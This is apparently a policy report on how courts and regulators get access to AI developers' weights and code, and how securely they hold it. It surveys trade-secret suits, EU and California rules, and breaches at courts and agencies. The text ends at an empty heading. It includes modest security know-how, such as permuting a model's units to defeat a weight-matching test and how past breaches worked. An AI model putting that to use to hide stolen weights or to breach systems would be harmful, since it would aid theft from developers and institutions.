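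Suppose an engineer leaves developer A for developer B and takes a recipe for training models. Finding a textbook method in both companies' code would not show that B used A's recipe. But suppose the recipe has 12 unusual settings, each of which could reasonably take any of ten values, and all 12 match in B's code. If B had picked each value independently and at random, the chance of a full match would be one in a trillion (10¹²). Real settings often depend on one another, so the true chance would be higher, but B would still need to explain the match.

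An expert needs both recipes to make this comparison. B's lawyers will also want A's recipe, to argue that it was common knowledge or that B's differs. The history of B's code matters too, because a complicated function that appeared in one day, soon after the engineer arrived, is more suspicious than one that B's staff built over months.

If the stolen item were a set of weights, the examiner might need to compare only a tiny part of the two models. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a retrained copy stays very close to the original. An examiner could pick 1,000 random positions in the same part of both models and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. For two models trained separately, the correlation would typically be within a few hundredths of zero, and for a retrained copy it would be close to 1. At 2 bytes per weight, the sample takes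 up 2 kilobytes, a billionth of the two-terabyte example model. A careful thief could defeat this test by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the numbers without changing the model's behaviour. The examiner would then need to analyse much more of both models, but still not on the plaintiff's premises.

### What the self-driving cases opened

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. A supplier had also mistakenly sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The board resembled Waymo's own.

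That May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return any of the downloaded files and let Waymo's lawyers and experts inspect all of Uber's work on lidar, including schematics, source code and emails. They did not find the 14,000 files on Uber's systems. An appeals court later made Uber hand over a report on Levandowski that it had commissioned before the purchase. The report showed that he had kept Google files. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles.

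Under the settlement, an independent software expert who worked for neither company then examined Uber's self-driving software. In 2019 Uber told its investors that the expert had made adverse findings about some of the software's functions, and that it might have to pay for a licence or redesign them. There is no publicly known leak of Uber's code from any of these inspections.

In another case, Tesla obtained an order against a rival it had not sued. Tesla had sued Guangzhi Cao, an engineer on its Autopilot driving system who had left for XMotors, the American arm of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. It then subpoenaed XMotors for evidence. In May 2020 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao* (2020) that XMotors had to produce its source code and the code's logs, because they were relevant to whether Cao had passed on Tesla's secrets. XMotors also had to produce forensic images, which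 are exact copies of everything on a storage device, often including deleted files.

Chhabria told the companies to discuss whether a neutral third party should examine the code first. His order did not require a neutral examiner, although some news reports said it did. A protective order covered the code in any case.

He also set limits. XMotors did not have to provide images of computers belonging to people it did not employ. Tesla had asked for material from the criminal case against another engineer, Xiaolang Zhang, whom prosecutors accused of stealing self-driving secrets from Apple before he could join XMotors. Chhabria called that material's relevance "speculative and tenuous". Tesla and Cao settled in 2021, so no court decided whether XMotors's code contained anything of Tesla's.

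A defendant that destroys evidence can lose without any comparison of code. In *WeRide v. Huang*, the self-driving company WeRide accused two former executives and a rival, AllRide, of taking its technology. In 2019 Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to preserve evidence. AllRide kept a setting that deleted emails after 90 days, and its staff moved to a chat app with disappearing messages. In April 2020 Davila punished AllRide and the two executives by ending their defence. He is now the judge in Apple's case against OpenAI.

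Some plaintiffs have strong evidence before they see a rival's files. In 2022, Valeo, a French car parts maker, was on a video call with Nvidia when an engineer who had moved from Valeo to Nvidia shared his screen and accidentally showed Valeo's source code. Valeo's staff took a screenshot. A German court convicted the engineer, and Valeo sued Nvidia in November 2023. The screenshot showed that the engineer had the code, but Valeo still had to prove what Nvidia had done with it.

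### Naming the secrets before the search

A California statute requires a plaintiff to list each alleged secret with "reasonable particularity" before discovery about it begins. The rule is meant to stop a plaintiff from reading a rival's code, finding a good idea in it and claiming the idea as its own. The list also helps a judge limit the search. Waymo started with 121 alleged secrets, and Alsup made it cut them to fewer than ten for trial.

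In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that this rule does not apply to claims under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The trial judge had thrown out most of the trade secrets that Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, had listed, because the company had not described them in enough detail early in the case. The Ninth Circuit held that courts should normally wait until summary judgment or trial, after discovery, to decide whether a description is detailed enough. A company that sues only under the federal act can therefore begin discovery with a vaguer list.

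Federal judges still control the timetable. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. The following January, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026), Judge Rita Lin was leaning towards pausing discovery until she had heard OpenAI's motion to dismiss. She also planned to set a deadline after which xAI could not add any secrets, an approach she had seen in patent cases. Unlike California's rule, such a deadline allows some discovery before the list of secrets is final, but it still stops the plaintiff from adding new claims indefinitely.

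Lin dismissed the suit in February and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), in the first ruling she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but had not shown misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims but did not get them. Its new complaint focused on OpenAI's hiring of Xuechen Li, an engineer who xAI said had admitted taking secrets about Grok. Lin ruled that asking a candidate about past projects is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft.

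The ruling concerned what xAI could allege against OpenAI, and Lin did not rule out that Li had taken something. xAI is not publicly known to have seen any of OpenAI's source code through the case. It had also asked for OpenAI's code in its Texas suit over ChatGPT on the iPhone, but the judge there denied the request.

### Apple's search of OpenAI

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products, a device company OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan and engineer Chang Liu. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's secrets to develop consumer devices, which OpenAI denies. The secrets concern hardware rather than model weights, but the case is the best current example of how a judge handles an AI company's files when a competitor wants to see them.

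After suing OpenAI, Apple offered not to seek an early injunction if OpenAI agreed to five conditions. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reports that OpenAI accepted three, agreeing to stop accessing Apple's confidential information, stop using or disclosing it, and preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on the other two, which were forensic inspections of devices, email, cloud storage and messaging systems, and a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's material.

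Apple also asked for some discovery ahead of the normal schedule. Davila granted part of that request on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

| What Apple wanted early | Davila's decision |
|---|---|
| Forensic images the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Guides, scripts and presentations used to interview Apple staff for OpenAI's hardware group | Granted |
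| Chat messages since January 2026 between Liu and Alyssa Peng, who is not a defendant | Granted |
| Sworn questioning of Liu, Tan, Peng and a fourth person | Granted for the first three; refused for now for the fourth |
| All research and development documents on metal finishes, power management or batteries for consumer devices | Refused; better left to ordinary discovery |
| Anything containing "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred until Apple defined the term more narrowly |

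Most of the items he granted concern how people behaved, and the only one he refused outright would have shown Apple what OpenAI was designing. Under the same distinction, a plaintiff in a dispute over AI models might get the engineers' messages and access logs first and have to wait for the training code.

Davila held a hearing on the injunction the next day. He said he was "highly likely" to grant it, but called a forensic inspection of every device and repository that held Apple's secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer answered that Apple would inspect only a small number of employees. About 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices.

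The companies then settled the injunction dispute through an agreement that Davila approved on 16 October. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's secrets. They also had 14 days to submit images of employees' devices and accounts that held Apple's information, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Apple's own expert, rather than a neutral one, inspects the images. The agreement leaves open whether anyone stole anything.

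Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). He also set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*, 2026).

OpenAI now accuses Apple of theft too. In counterclaims on 27 November, it alleged that Apple had gained confidential information by rehiring an employee after six months at OpenAI, where the employee had seen details of a new device and the plans for later ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denies using the employee for that purpose. OpenAI had earlier said that this person sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. To prove its counterclaims, OpenAI will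 want to search Apple's files, just as Apple is searching OpenAI's.

### Who does the looking?

An attorneys' eyes only label keeps a rival's secrets from the plaintiff's engineers and executives. It is harder to decide whether the plaintiff's in-house lawyers should see them. They owe the same professional duties as outside lawyers, but many also advise on products, prices and contracts.

In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's trade secrets but let an independent consultant review them. The court worried that even an honest lawyer who advised the company on many subjects could not avoid using what he had read in his work. Courts ask whether a lawyer takes part in "competitive decision-making", meaning business decisions that information about a rival could influence. The same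 concern led to the exclusion of the expert Ben Zhao in the artists' suit over image generators.

If a neutral expert examines the code, the plaintiff's side does not need to see most of it. In a case like Tesla's, the expert could search both companies' code for passages that match even if someone has changed the names and comments, and show the plaintiff's expert only those passages. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and can appoint a "special master" to manage disputes over evidence, as Alsup did in the Waymo case.

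A neutral examiner costs money and may miss a similarity that the plaintiff's expert would recognise. The security of the examiner's computers also matters more than usual, because a thief who broke into them could take both companies' code. An examiner who worked on each company's premises in turn, and took away only short fingerprints of each function, would avoid most of that risk.

| Filter | What it stops | What can get past it |
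|---|---|---|
| Testing the complaint before discovery | A suit with no facts behind it | A plausible suit with a weak case |
| Naming the secrets first | Claiming an idea after finding it in the rival's code | A vague list, or a very long one |
| Outside lawyers and experts only | The plaintiff's engineers reading the code | An expert's memory; a careless disclosure |
| Bar on competitive decision-makers | In-house lawyers who help shape products or prices | Outside advisers whose later advice draws on what they saw |
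| Neutral expert first | The plaintiff's side seeing code that does not match | A break-in at the neutral's office |

The five measures reduce how many people see the code and how much of it they see. This only indirectly helps protect the code from a hacker who targets those people.

### Do companies sue in order to look?

OpenAI argued that Apple's early discovery requests had little to do with the injunction and seemed aimed at "gaining an improper peek" at OpenAI's product plans, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple renews push for expedited discovery in OpenAI trade secret misappropriation lawsuit*. The defendants told Judge Davila that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. He found the argument "not entirely frivolous" because some of the requests were very broad, but said the defendants were ignoring the preliminary list of secrets Apple had already given them.

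This is the best evidence for the fear that companies use lawsuits to get a rival's secrets, and it is fairly weak. A company with a real grievance also has a reason to ask for too much, because it doesn't know where the stolen material went and expects the judge to cut the request. Tesla may have sought material about Zhang to find a rival's secrets, or to show that XMotors made a habit of hiring people who brought stolen files. xAI's requests in two suits show that it wanted to see OpenAI's code, but it had a legal reason to ask in each.

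There are stronger reasons to doubt that suing is a good way to spy. In most of these cases the plaintiff had some evidence before it sued, such as Waymo's download records or Valeo's screenshot. Its engineers normally can't read what its lawyers obtain. The plaintiff must also describe its own secrets and risks a countersuit that may open its files, as Apple has found. Before the October orders, Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* said that discovery could force both companies to reveal how they develop hardware and protect confidential information.

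A company that wanted to learn a competitor's methods would probably learn more by hiring a few of the competitor's engineers than by suing. Hiring is also cheaper and faster. An engineer who moves to a rival can legally bring years of general skill and experience, and can start work the next day.

A more realistic danger is that a company with a genuine claim uses it to see more than the claim requires. It might work out roughly when a rival will release a product from the dates in a schedule, or from changes in its own lawyers' advice about settlement. Narrow requests and neutral experts help prevent this, but a rule that only tests whether the plaintiff has a plausible case does not.

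### What a real victim loses without access

If a judge refuses access, a company that has suffered a theft may be unable to prove it. Lin's approach in the xAI case shows the difficulty. A plaintiff needs facts about the defendant's conduct to get past a motion to dismiss, and many of those facts are in the defendant's messages and code. If discovery waits until after that motion, a thief who leaves no trace outside the company has an advantage over a careless one.

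Evidence can also disappear while the companies argue. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March 2026, and that in June he told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants answered that Apple had not claimed that either of them deleted or restored anything. Davila did not choose between the experts, but he accepted that logs and similar traces were at risk. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's concern "well-taken". A judge can reduce this risk without showing the plaintiff anything, by ordering the defendant to make forensic images immediately and leave them with a neutral custodian.

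Delay causes harm that preserving the evidence can't prevent. Apple argued that each day gave OpenAI more time to build the stolen knowledge into its hardware, and that under the normal schedule it could wait "months or years" to question the main witnesses. World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware* describes Apple's concern that it might never recover secrets once they were part of a commercial product.

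By the time a court rules, a stolen AI method could have lost much of its value as a secret. At the pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, a method that halves the computing a model needs gives a developer about an eight-month lead. Apple's case will take a little over 12 months from complaint to trial, so a developer on a similar timetable could win its case months after that lead had gone.

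## Must regulators, courts and experts meet the developer's security standard?

None of the main EU or US rules on compelled access requires the recipient of a model's weights to protect them as well as the developer does. They call for "adequate", "appropriate" or "reasonable" security and seldom specify which attackers it should stop. Developers have no fixed level to meet either. The EU dropped a draft requirement for SL3 protection, and California holds each company only to its own published promises. But a developer that signs the EU's code of practice accepts 25 specific security objectives, and no comparable list covers weights held by a regulator, a court or an expert.

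### How the EU's code lost its SL3 requirement

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote, would have committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to working towards SL4 or SL5. The commitment would have covered algorithmic insights, training data and training code as well as weights.

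The final text of July 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not specify a security level. Each signatory defines its own "Security Goal", which must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers it expects. The text cites RAND's study only as an example of guidance that developers can compare themselves with when they report to the AI Office.

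The final text is more specific about methods. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- strong encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access;
- limits on how fast data can leave through any connection to the weights;
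- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach them.

A developer that can't use a listed measure must find another that achieves the same objective. A developer that used every listed measure would probably have much of what RAND expects at SL3. The lack of a specified level matters more if a developer wants to do less, because the AI Office would have to argue that the developer's chosen goal was too low. Under the draft, the AI Office would only have had to show that the developer had not met SL3.

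The duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, or earlier if someone else publishes a more capable model. They do not fit compelled access well. If a regulator took a copy, the developer could enter the copy's location in the register but could not control the machine that held it. The background checks also would not cover an expert the Commission appointed, because that expert would be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor.

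Under the code, even evaluators hired by the developer need only "appropriate" information security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential material. Its drafters evidently did not think every examiner needed the developer's full set of controls.

### California enforces the companies' own promises

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its practices, including how it secures unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, according to its text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

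A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

SB 53 makes companies' published promises enforceable, which also gives them a reason to promise less. For example, California would struggle to penalise Google or Anthropic for not meeting RAND security levels that they have only recommended to the industry. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, though it may redact details to protect its security.

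These duties do not pass to someone who receives the weights. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so an expert who only holds a copy is not one. The framework must also deal with "unauthorized" transfers, but a transfer under a court order is hardly unauthorized.

The two regimes also differ on reporting theft. Under the EU code, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that someone has stolen its weights. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, or counts as another kind of critical incident.

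### What the Commission owes the developer

According to the text of the AI Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and national authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

The Act's necessity test may help a developer more than the cybersecurity duty does. It is stricter than the implementing regulation's "appropriate" standard, and the Act prevails over the regulation. Since almost every known test can run without the examiner taking a copy of the model, the Commission would struggle to show that it strictly needed one.

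The cybersecurity duty doesn't list any measures or specify a class of attacker. The same article is much more specific about the documentation of certain AI systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. Those documents must stay on the authority's premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may see them or receive a copy. The EU's lawmakers did not write a similar rule for weights.

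Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, but it sets no specific requirements for the foreign regulator's computers.

Regulation 2023/2841, which covers the cybersecurity of the EU's own institutions, sets more detailed duties. Institutions must encrypt data, look for malicious software and make multifactor authentication the norm (Council of the European Union, 2023). They must also assess their own security at least every two years. The regulation entered into force on 7 January 2024, according to European Sources Online, so the deadline for each institution's first cybersecurity plan passed in January 2026.

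Security must be "commensurate to the cybersecurity risks posed". The Commission judges what that means for its own systems, and the regulation does not require it to match the security of the company that supplied the data. Read strictly, the standard could still require very strong security, because a foreign intelligence service might target a frontier model's weights.

An Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board supervises compliance. The Commission has a seat on it and provides its secretariat, but cannot vote on measures against itself. The board can issue warnings, request an outside audit, and recommend that member states and other institutions temporarily stop sending data. Its measures do not include fines. The EU treaties let a company claim compensation for damage that the institutions unlawfully cause, but compensation would not recover a stolen copy of the weights.

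### Could the weights become classified information?

Regulation 2023/2841 largely excludes systems that handle EU classified information, which have their own, stricter rules. At the top three of the four classification levels, people need security clearance, and the information must stay on approved systems and in protected areas.

A company's file is not classified merely because it is valuable, but the Commission might be able to classify its own copy on the ground that a leak could harm the EU or its member states. Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to do this, and nobody has publicly tested whether it could lawfully classify a private developer's weights.

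Classifying the copy would probably bring its protection closer to the developer's standard, but it would make an examination harder to arrange. The Commission would need experts who had security clearance and understood frontier models, and an approved computing cluster large enough to run the model.

### Two kinds of expert in a Commission case

Under Article 3(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission must assess whether an expert has information security protocols, or access to someone else's, before appointing them to evaluate a model. The expert must then commit to "appropriate security protocols" for the length of the appointment. The regulation does not set a threshold for passing the assessment.

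The experts also have cybersecurity and deletion duties under Article 78, and a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after their work ends. If an expert fails to protect confidential information, the only sanction provided in the regulation is ending the appointment. The expert could also owe damages under a contract or national trade secret law.

The rules are looser for the outside lawyers and technical experts whom an accused developer hires to read the Commission's file. Article 8 of the regulation binds them to secrecy, but it sets no security standard for their computers and no penalty. Article 78 does not clearly cover them, because it places the cybersecurity duty on authorities.

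The Commission can add security conditions when it sets the terms of disclosure. If it sends the files electronically without such conditions, the security of a developer's secrets may depend on a law firm working for a competitor.

### US courts set their own security rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US government agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, to follow common security standards. Executive branch officials supervise their compliance. The Act's definition of an agency does not include the courts. The federal judiciary sets its own security policy and may adopt the same standards, but those officials cannot order it to.

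The courts have a stricter procedure for a few documents. In January 2021, after a suspected breach of their electronic filing system, the judiciary told courts to keep "highly sensitive documents" out of it. Lawyers file these on paper or on a secure device, and the court stores them on a computer with no network connection. Several district courts' orders define the category to include extremely sensitive commercial information that is likely to interest a foreign power. A frontier model's weights fit that description well, although a judge would still have to decide whether they qualified.

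The procedure covers only material filed with the court. Under the federal rules, the two sides normally exchange discovery material directly and file only the parts they use. The plaintiff's expert might therefore have a full copy of the weights that the procedure does not cover, while the judge never receives one.

### Reasonable care by lawyers and experts

American lawyers answer to the professional rules of their state. Most states base these on the American Bar Association's model rules, which require "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access to information about a client's case. The association's commentary lists factors that help decide what is reasonable:

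- how sensitive the information is;
- how likely a disclosure is without further safeguards;
- how much those safeguards would cost;
- how difficult they would be to use;
- how far they would hinder the lawyer's work for clients.

A lawyer who held a frontier model's weights would have to do far more to protect them than to protect an ordinary contract. But a ten-person firm could use the same factors to argue that building SL3 protection for one case would be unreasonable. Disciplinary authorities usually consider whether a lawyer's precautions were reasonable only after something has gone wrong. The association's 2018 opinion on data breaches concerns a lawyer's duty to tell clients about a breach, and the developer on the other side is not a client.

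A software engineer who gives expert evidence may have no professional licence to lose. The expert's duties come mainly from the protective order, the undertaking experts must sign under it, and the contract with the law firm. The firm's lawyers must also supervise the people they hire. The template protective order from the federal court in San Francisco requires recipients to store protected material securely and limit access to authorised people, but it sets no technical standard for their systems.

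The source code rules in the OpenAI order are more exact, but they may not cover weights. A judge could order an expert to match the developer's security. The sealed protocol for OpenAI's training data in *Tremblay* may contain such a requirement.

### The duties side by side

| Who has the duty | Source of the duty | Level of security | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the EU | AI Act; voluntary code of practice | A goal the developer sets, plus 25 objectives | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models |
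| Large developer in California | SB 53 | Whatever its own framework promises | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Commission | Article 78; Regulation 2023/2841 | "Adequate and effective"; in proportion to the risk | The Commission itself; the cybersecurity board | Warnings, audits, advice to stop sending data |
| National authorities in the EU | Article 78 | "Adequate and effective" | Article 78 names nobody | Article 78 names none |
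| Commission's experts | Article 78; Article 3 of the implementing regulation | "Adequate and effective"; "appropriate" protocols | Commission | Loss of the appointment |
| Accused developer's outside lawyers and experts | Article 8 of the implementing regulation | None in the article; the Commission can add terms | Commission | Article 8 names none |
| US federal courts | The judiciary's own policies | Set by the judiciary; offline storage for a few filings | The judiciary | No fine |
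| US lawyers | State professional rules; protective order | "Reasonable efforts", plus the order's terms | State disciplinary authority; judge | Discipline; court sanctions |
| Experts in US lawsuits | Protective order; signed undertaking | The order's terms | Judge | Contempt of court |

Some of these gaps are certain from the wording of the rules. SB 53 does not cover a person who only receives weights, and the EU code binds only the developers that sign it. The security law that applies to US agencies does not cover US courts. The Commission's experts must have "appropriate" protocols, while a developer that signs the code must keep a register of copies, run background checks and encrypt the weights, or take equivalent measures.

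Elsewhere the texts leave the question open. The Commission must set conditions in each access decision, and it could use them to commit itself to the developer's security standard. It could also require strong security when it advertises for experts. It does not have to do either, and no publicly known access decision shows which it prefers. In the United States, the answer depends on the terms that the lawyers negotiate and the judge approves.

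### Is a promise of secrecy enough?

A defender of the present rules could reply that recipients don't need to meet the developer's security standard because other protections make up for their weaker security. Regulators and lawyers have duties of confidentiality. A US federal official who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can go to prison, and so can anyone who steals one. Access is also usually short and supervised, whereas a developer has to guard its weights every day for years.

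This reply is strong against a careless or tempted examiner, who has a career to lose. It is much weaker against a hacker working for a foreign government, who signed no undertaking and is unlikely ever to face an American or European court. The examiner's undertaking helps against such hackers only if it leads examiners to improve their security.

Limiting how long an examiner keeps a copy does not help much either. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer, and a 20% chance each year of stealing a copy kept at an expert's office. If the risk is steady over time, four weeks at the office carry about a 1.7% chance of theft, more than a whole year at the developer. The real risk could be higher, since attackers may learn from a lawsuit's public timetable when to try. Over a fast connection, they could copy the two-terabyte example model in under five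 hours.

Supervision works better because it can keep the weights off the expert's systems. If the expert examines the model in the developer's secure room, a hacker who breaks into the expert's office finds notes and perhaps test results, but no weights. Remote access is somewhat riskier because the hacker could steal the expert's login, but the developer's limits on copying would still apply unless the order had relaxed them.

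The reply therefore justifies lower security only for examiners who never hold the weights. Anyone who takes a copy needs to protect it against the same attackers as the developer does, though not necessarily with the same equipment. The EU code already gives developers this flexibility, letting them replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Requiring every examiner to match the developer's security would go too far. RAND described SL5 as impossible in 2024, and few regulators could build even SL4. Under such a rule, a developer that reached a very high level could refuse all inspection because no examiner was secure enough. If the rule applied only to examiners who take custody of the weights, a regulator with ordinary office computers could still send its experts to the developer.

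## How often have regulators, courts and law firms been breached?

Attackers have broken into the US federal courts' filing system at least twice since 2020, and the European Commission disclosed three attacks in 2026. Financial and medical regulators and several large law firms have also lost confidential files. These cases can't be used to calculate a yearly rate, because some victims never notice a breach and others never disclose one. None of these breaches is known to have exposed a model's weights, but that is weak evidence that such institutions could protect them, since none of the victims is publicly known to have held a frontier model. AI developers have lost secrets too, so it is fairer to judge these institutions against developers' record than against perfect security.

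### Sealed files in the US courts

Lawyers in federal cases file documents through an electronic system called CM/ECF. A judge can seal a document to hide it from the public, but sealed documents have usually stayed in the same system. Some contain companies' proprietary information, according to U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025).

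The judiciary disclosed the first breach in January 2021, soon after investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, which the courts used to monitor their networks. The US government blamed Russian hackers for the SolarWinds attack. A former chairman of the House Judiciary Committee attributed the court breach to "three hostile foreign actors", according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the Chief Justice (Wyden (2025)). When Wyden wrote the letter, almost five years after the breach, the judiciary had not publicly explained what happened.

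The courts then introduced paper and offline filing, but only for their most sensitive documents. They expected that sealed filings in many civil cases could stay online (U.S. Courts, *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach*, 2021). Most lawsuits against AI developers are civil, so a sealed extract from a developer's code could have remained in the system that hackers had just entered.

The second breach lasted longer. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reports that the attackers used stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server, kept their access for years and searched specifically for sealed records. Two unnamed people blamed a Russian state group. In autumn 2024 the judiciary hired a security company to deal with the breach, but it made its public statement only on 7 August 2025, the day after Politico reported the attack.

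Wyden blames weak management. Since 2015, executive agencies have had to use multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. The courts planned to require it for the filing system only by the end of 2025. Wyden is a persistent critic of the judiciary, but Michael Scudder, the judge who leads its technology committee, also told Congress that the software was outdated and needed replacing.

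Courts changed their rules again after the second breach. Some went back to paper for every sealed document, while Maryland's federal court did so only in criminal cases, as Court Watch found. In September 2025 more than 20 courts adopted a different rule, under which lawyers may file sealed documents online but nobody can view them electronically (Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025)). A stolen password should therefore no longer give access to a sealed file, though someone who broke into the server might still reach it. The judiciary has also brought forward its replacement system by two to three years, and six district courts were due to start testing parts of it in 2026 (Bloomberg's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026)).

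A thief who stole these files would mostly gain knowledge about an AI developer, such as quoted code or an expert's report. For example, the sealed security protocol for OpenAI's training data in *Tremblay* describes the defences around the dataset, though there is no sign that anyone has stolen it.

Attackers have also hit a federal court contractor and a state court system. In October 2026, an attack on the contractor BAE Systems disrupted the service that sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court (U.S. Courts, 2026, *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations*). BAE said the attackers took no data (Greig, 2026, *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*). That month, hackers also stole personal data on 1.3 million people from Arizona's courts after someone clicked on a link in an email (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Arizona court hack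 leads to theft of over 1 million American's data*).

### Six minutes at the SEC

American companies send their financial results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can submit a test filing first to check that the system will accept it. In 2016, some companies put real, unpublished earnings in their test filings, and hackers stole thousands of these filings.

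The Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* lists phishing emails, malicious software and directory traversal as the methods of attack. In directory traversal, the attacker alters the file path in a request so that the server returns a file from a folder it should keep private.

One company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and six minutes later the hackers copied it to a server in Lithuania. By 3:59 p.m. an accomplice had bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company published its results at 4:02 p.m., and the accomplice made more than $270,000 by selling the shares over the next day. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders traded on stolen results before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million in total.

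Requiring the SEC to delete each test at the end of the day would have been too late to prevent the loss. The companies could have avoided it by testing the system with invented numbers, which would have worked just as well. Similarly, a developer can give an examiner only what a test needs.

The SEC found and fixed the software flaw in 2016. It did not learn until August 2017 that thieves might have traded on the files, according to the public statement quoted in Kimpel (2017), in *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*. Its new chairman heard about the intrusion the same month (Clayton (2019), in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*). The thefts took place while trading firms were telling another US agency, the CFTC, that it could not keep their source code safe.

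### Vaccine files and bank examinations

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a breach in December 2020, while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech said the attackers had viewed documents about their vaccine. The EMA confirmed that files belonging to outside companies appeared online in January 2021.

Gizmodo reported that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant had blamed the Chinese and Russian governments for breaching the EMA. The newspaper's sources said that Chinese spies got in through a German university in the first half of 2020, and that Russian hackers later exploited flaws in the EMA's two-step login and had access for more than a month. The EMA had not named a culprit at that point.

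According to the EMA, the published emails were genuine, but the attackers had combined messages from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole an AI regulator's test results could similarly edit them to make a model look more or less dangerous, and the regulator might have to release more confidential material to correct the record.

Hackers gained access to emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. In February 2025 the OCC noticed unusual activity by an administrator's account in staff mailboxes, and in April it told Congress that some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported at the time that the hackers had read about 150,000 emails since mid-2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had cut back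 on sending the agency information electronically. If an AI regulator were breached, developers might also become reluctant to share information with it, which would weaken its inspections even if no weights had leaked.

### Three attacks on the European Commission

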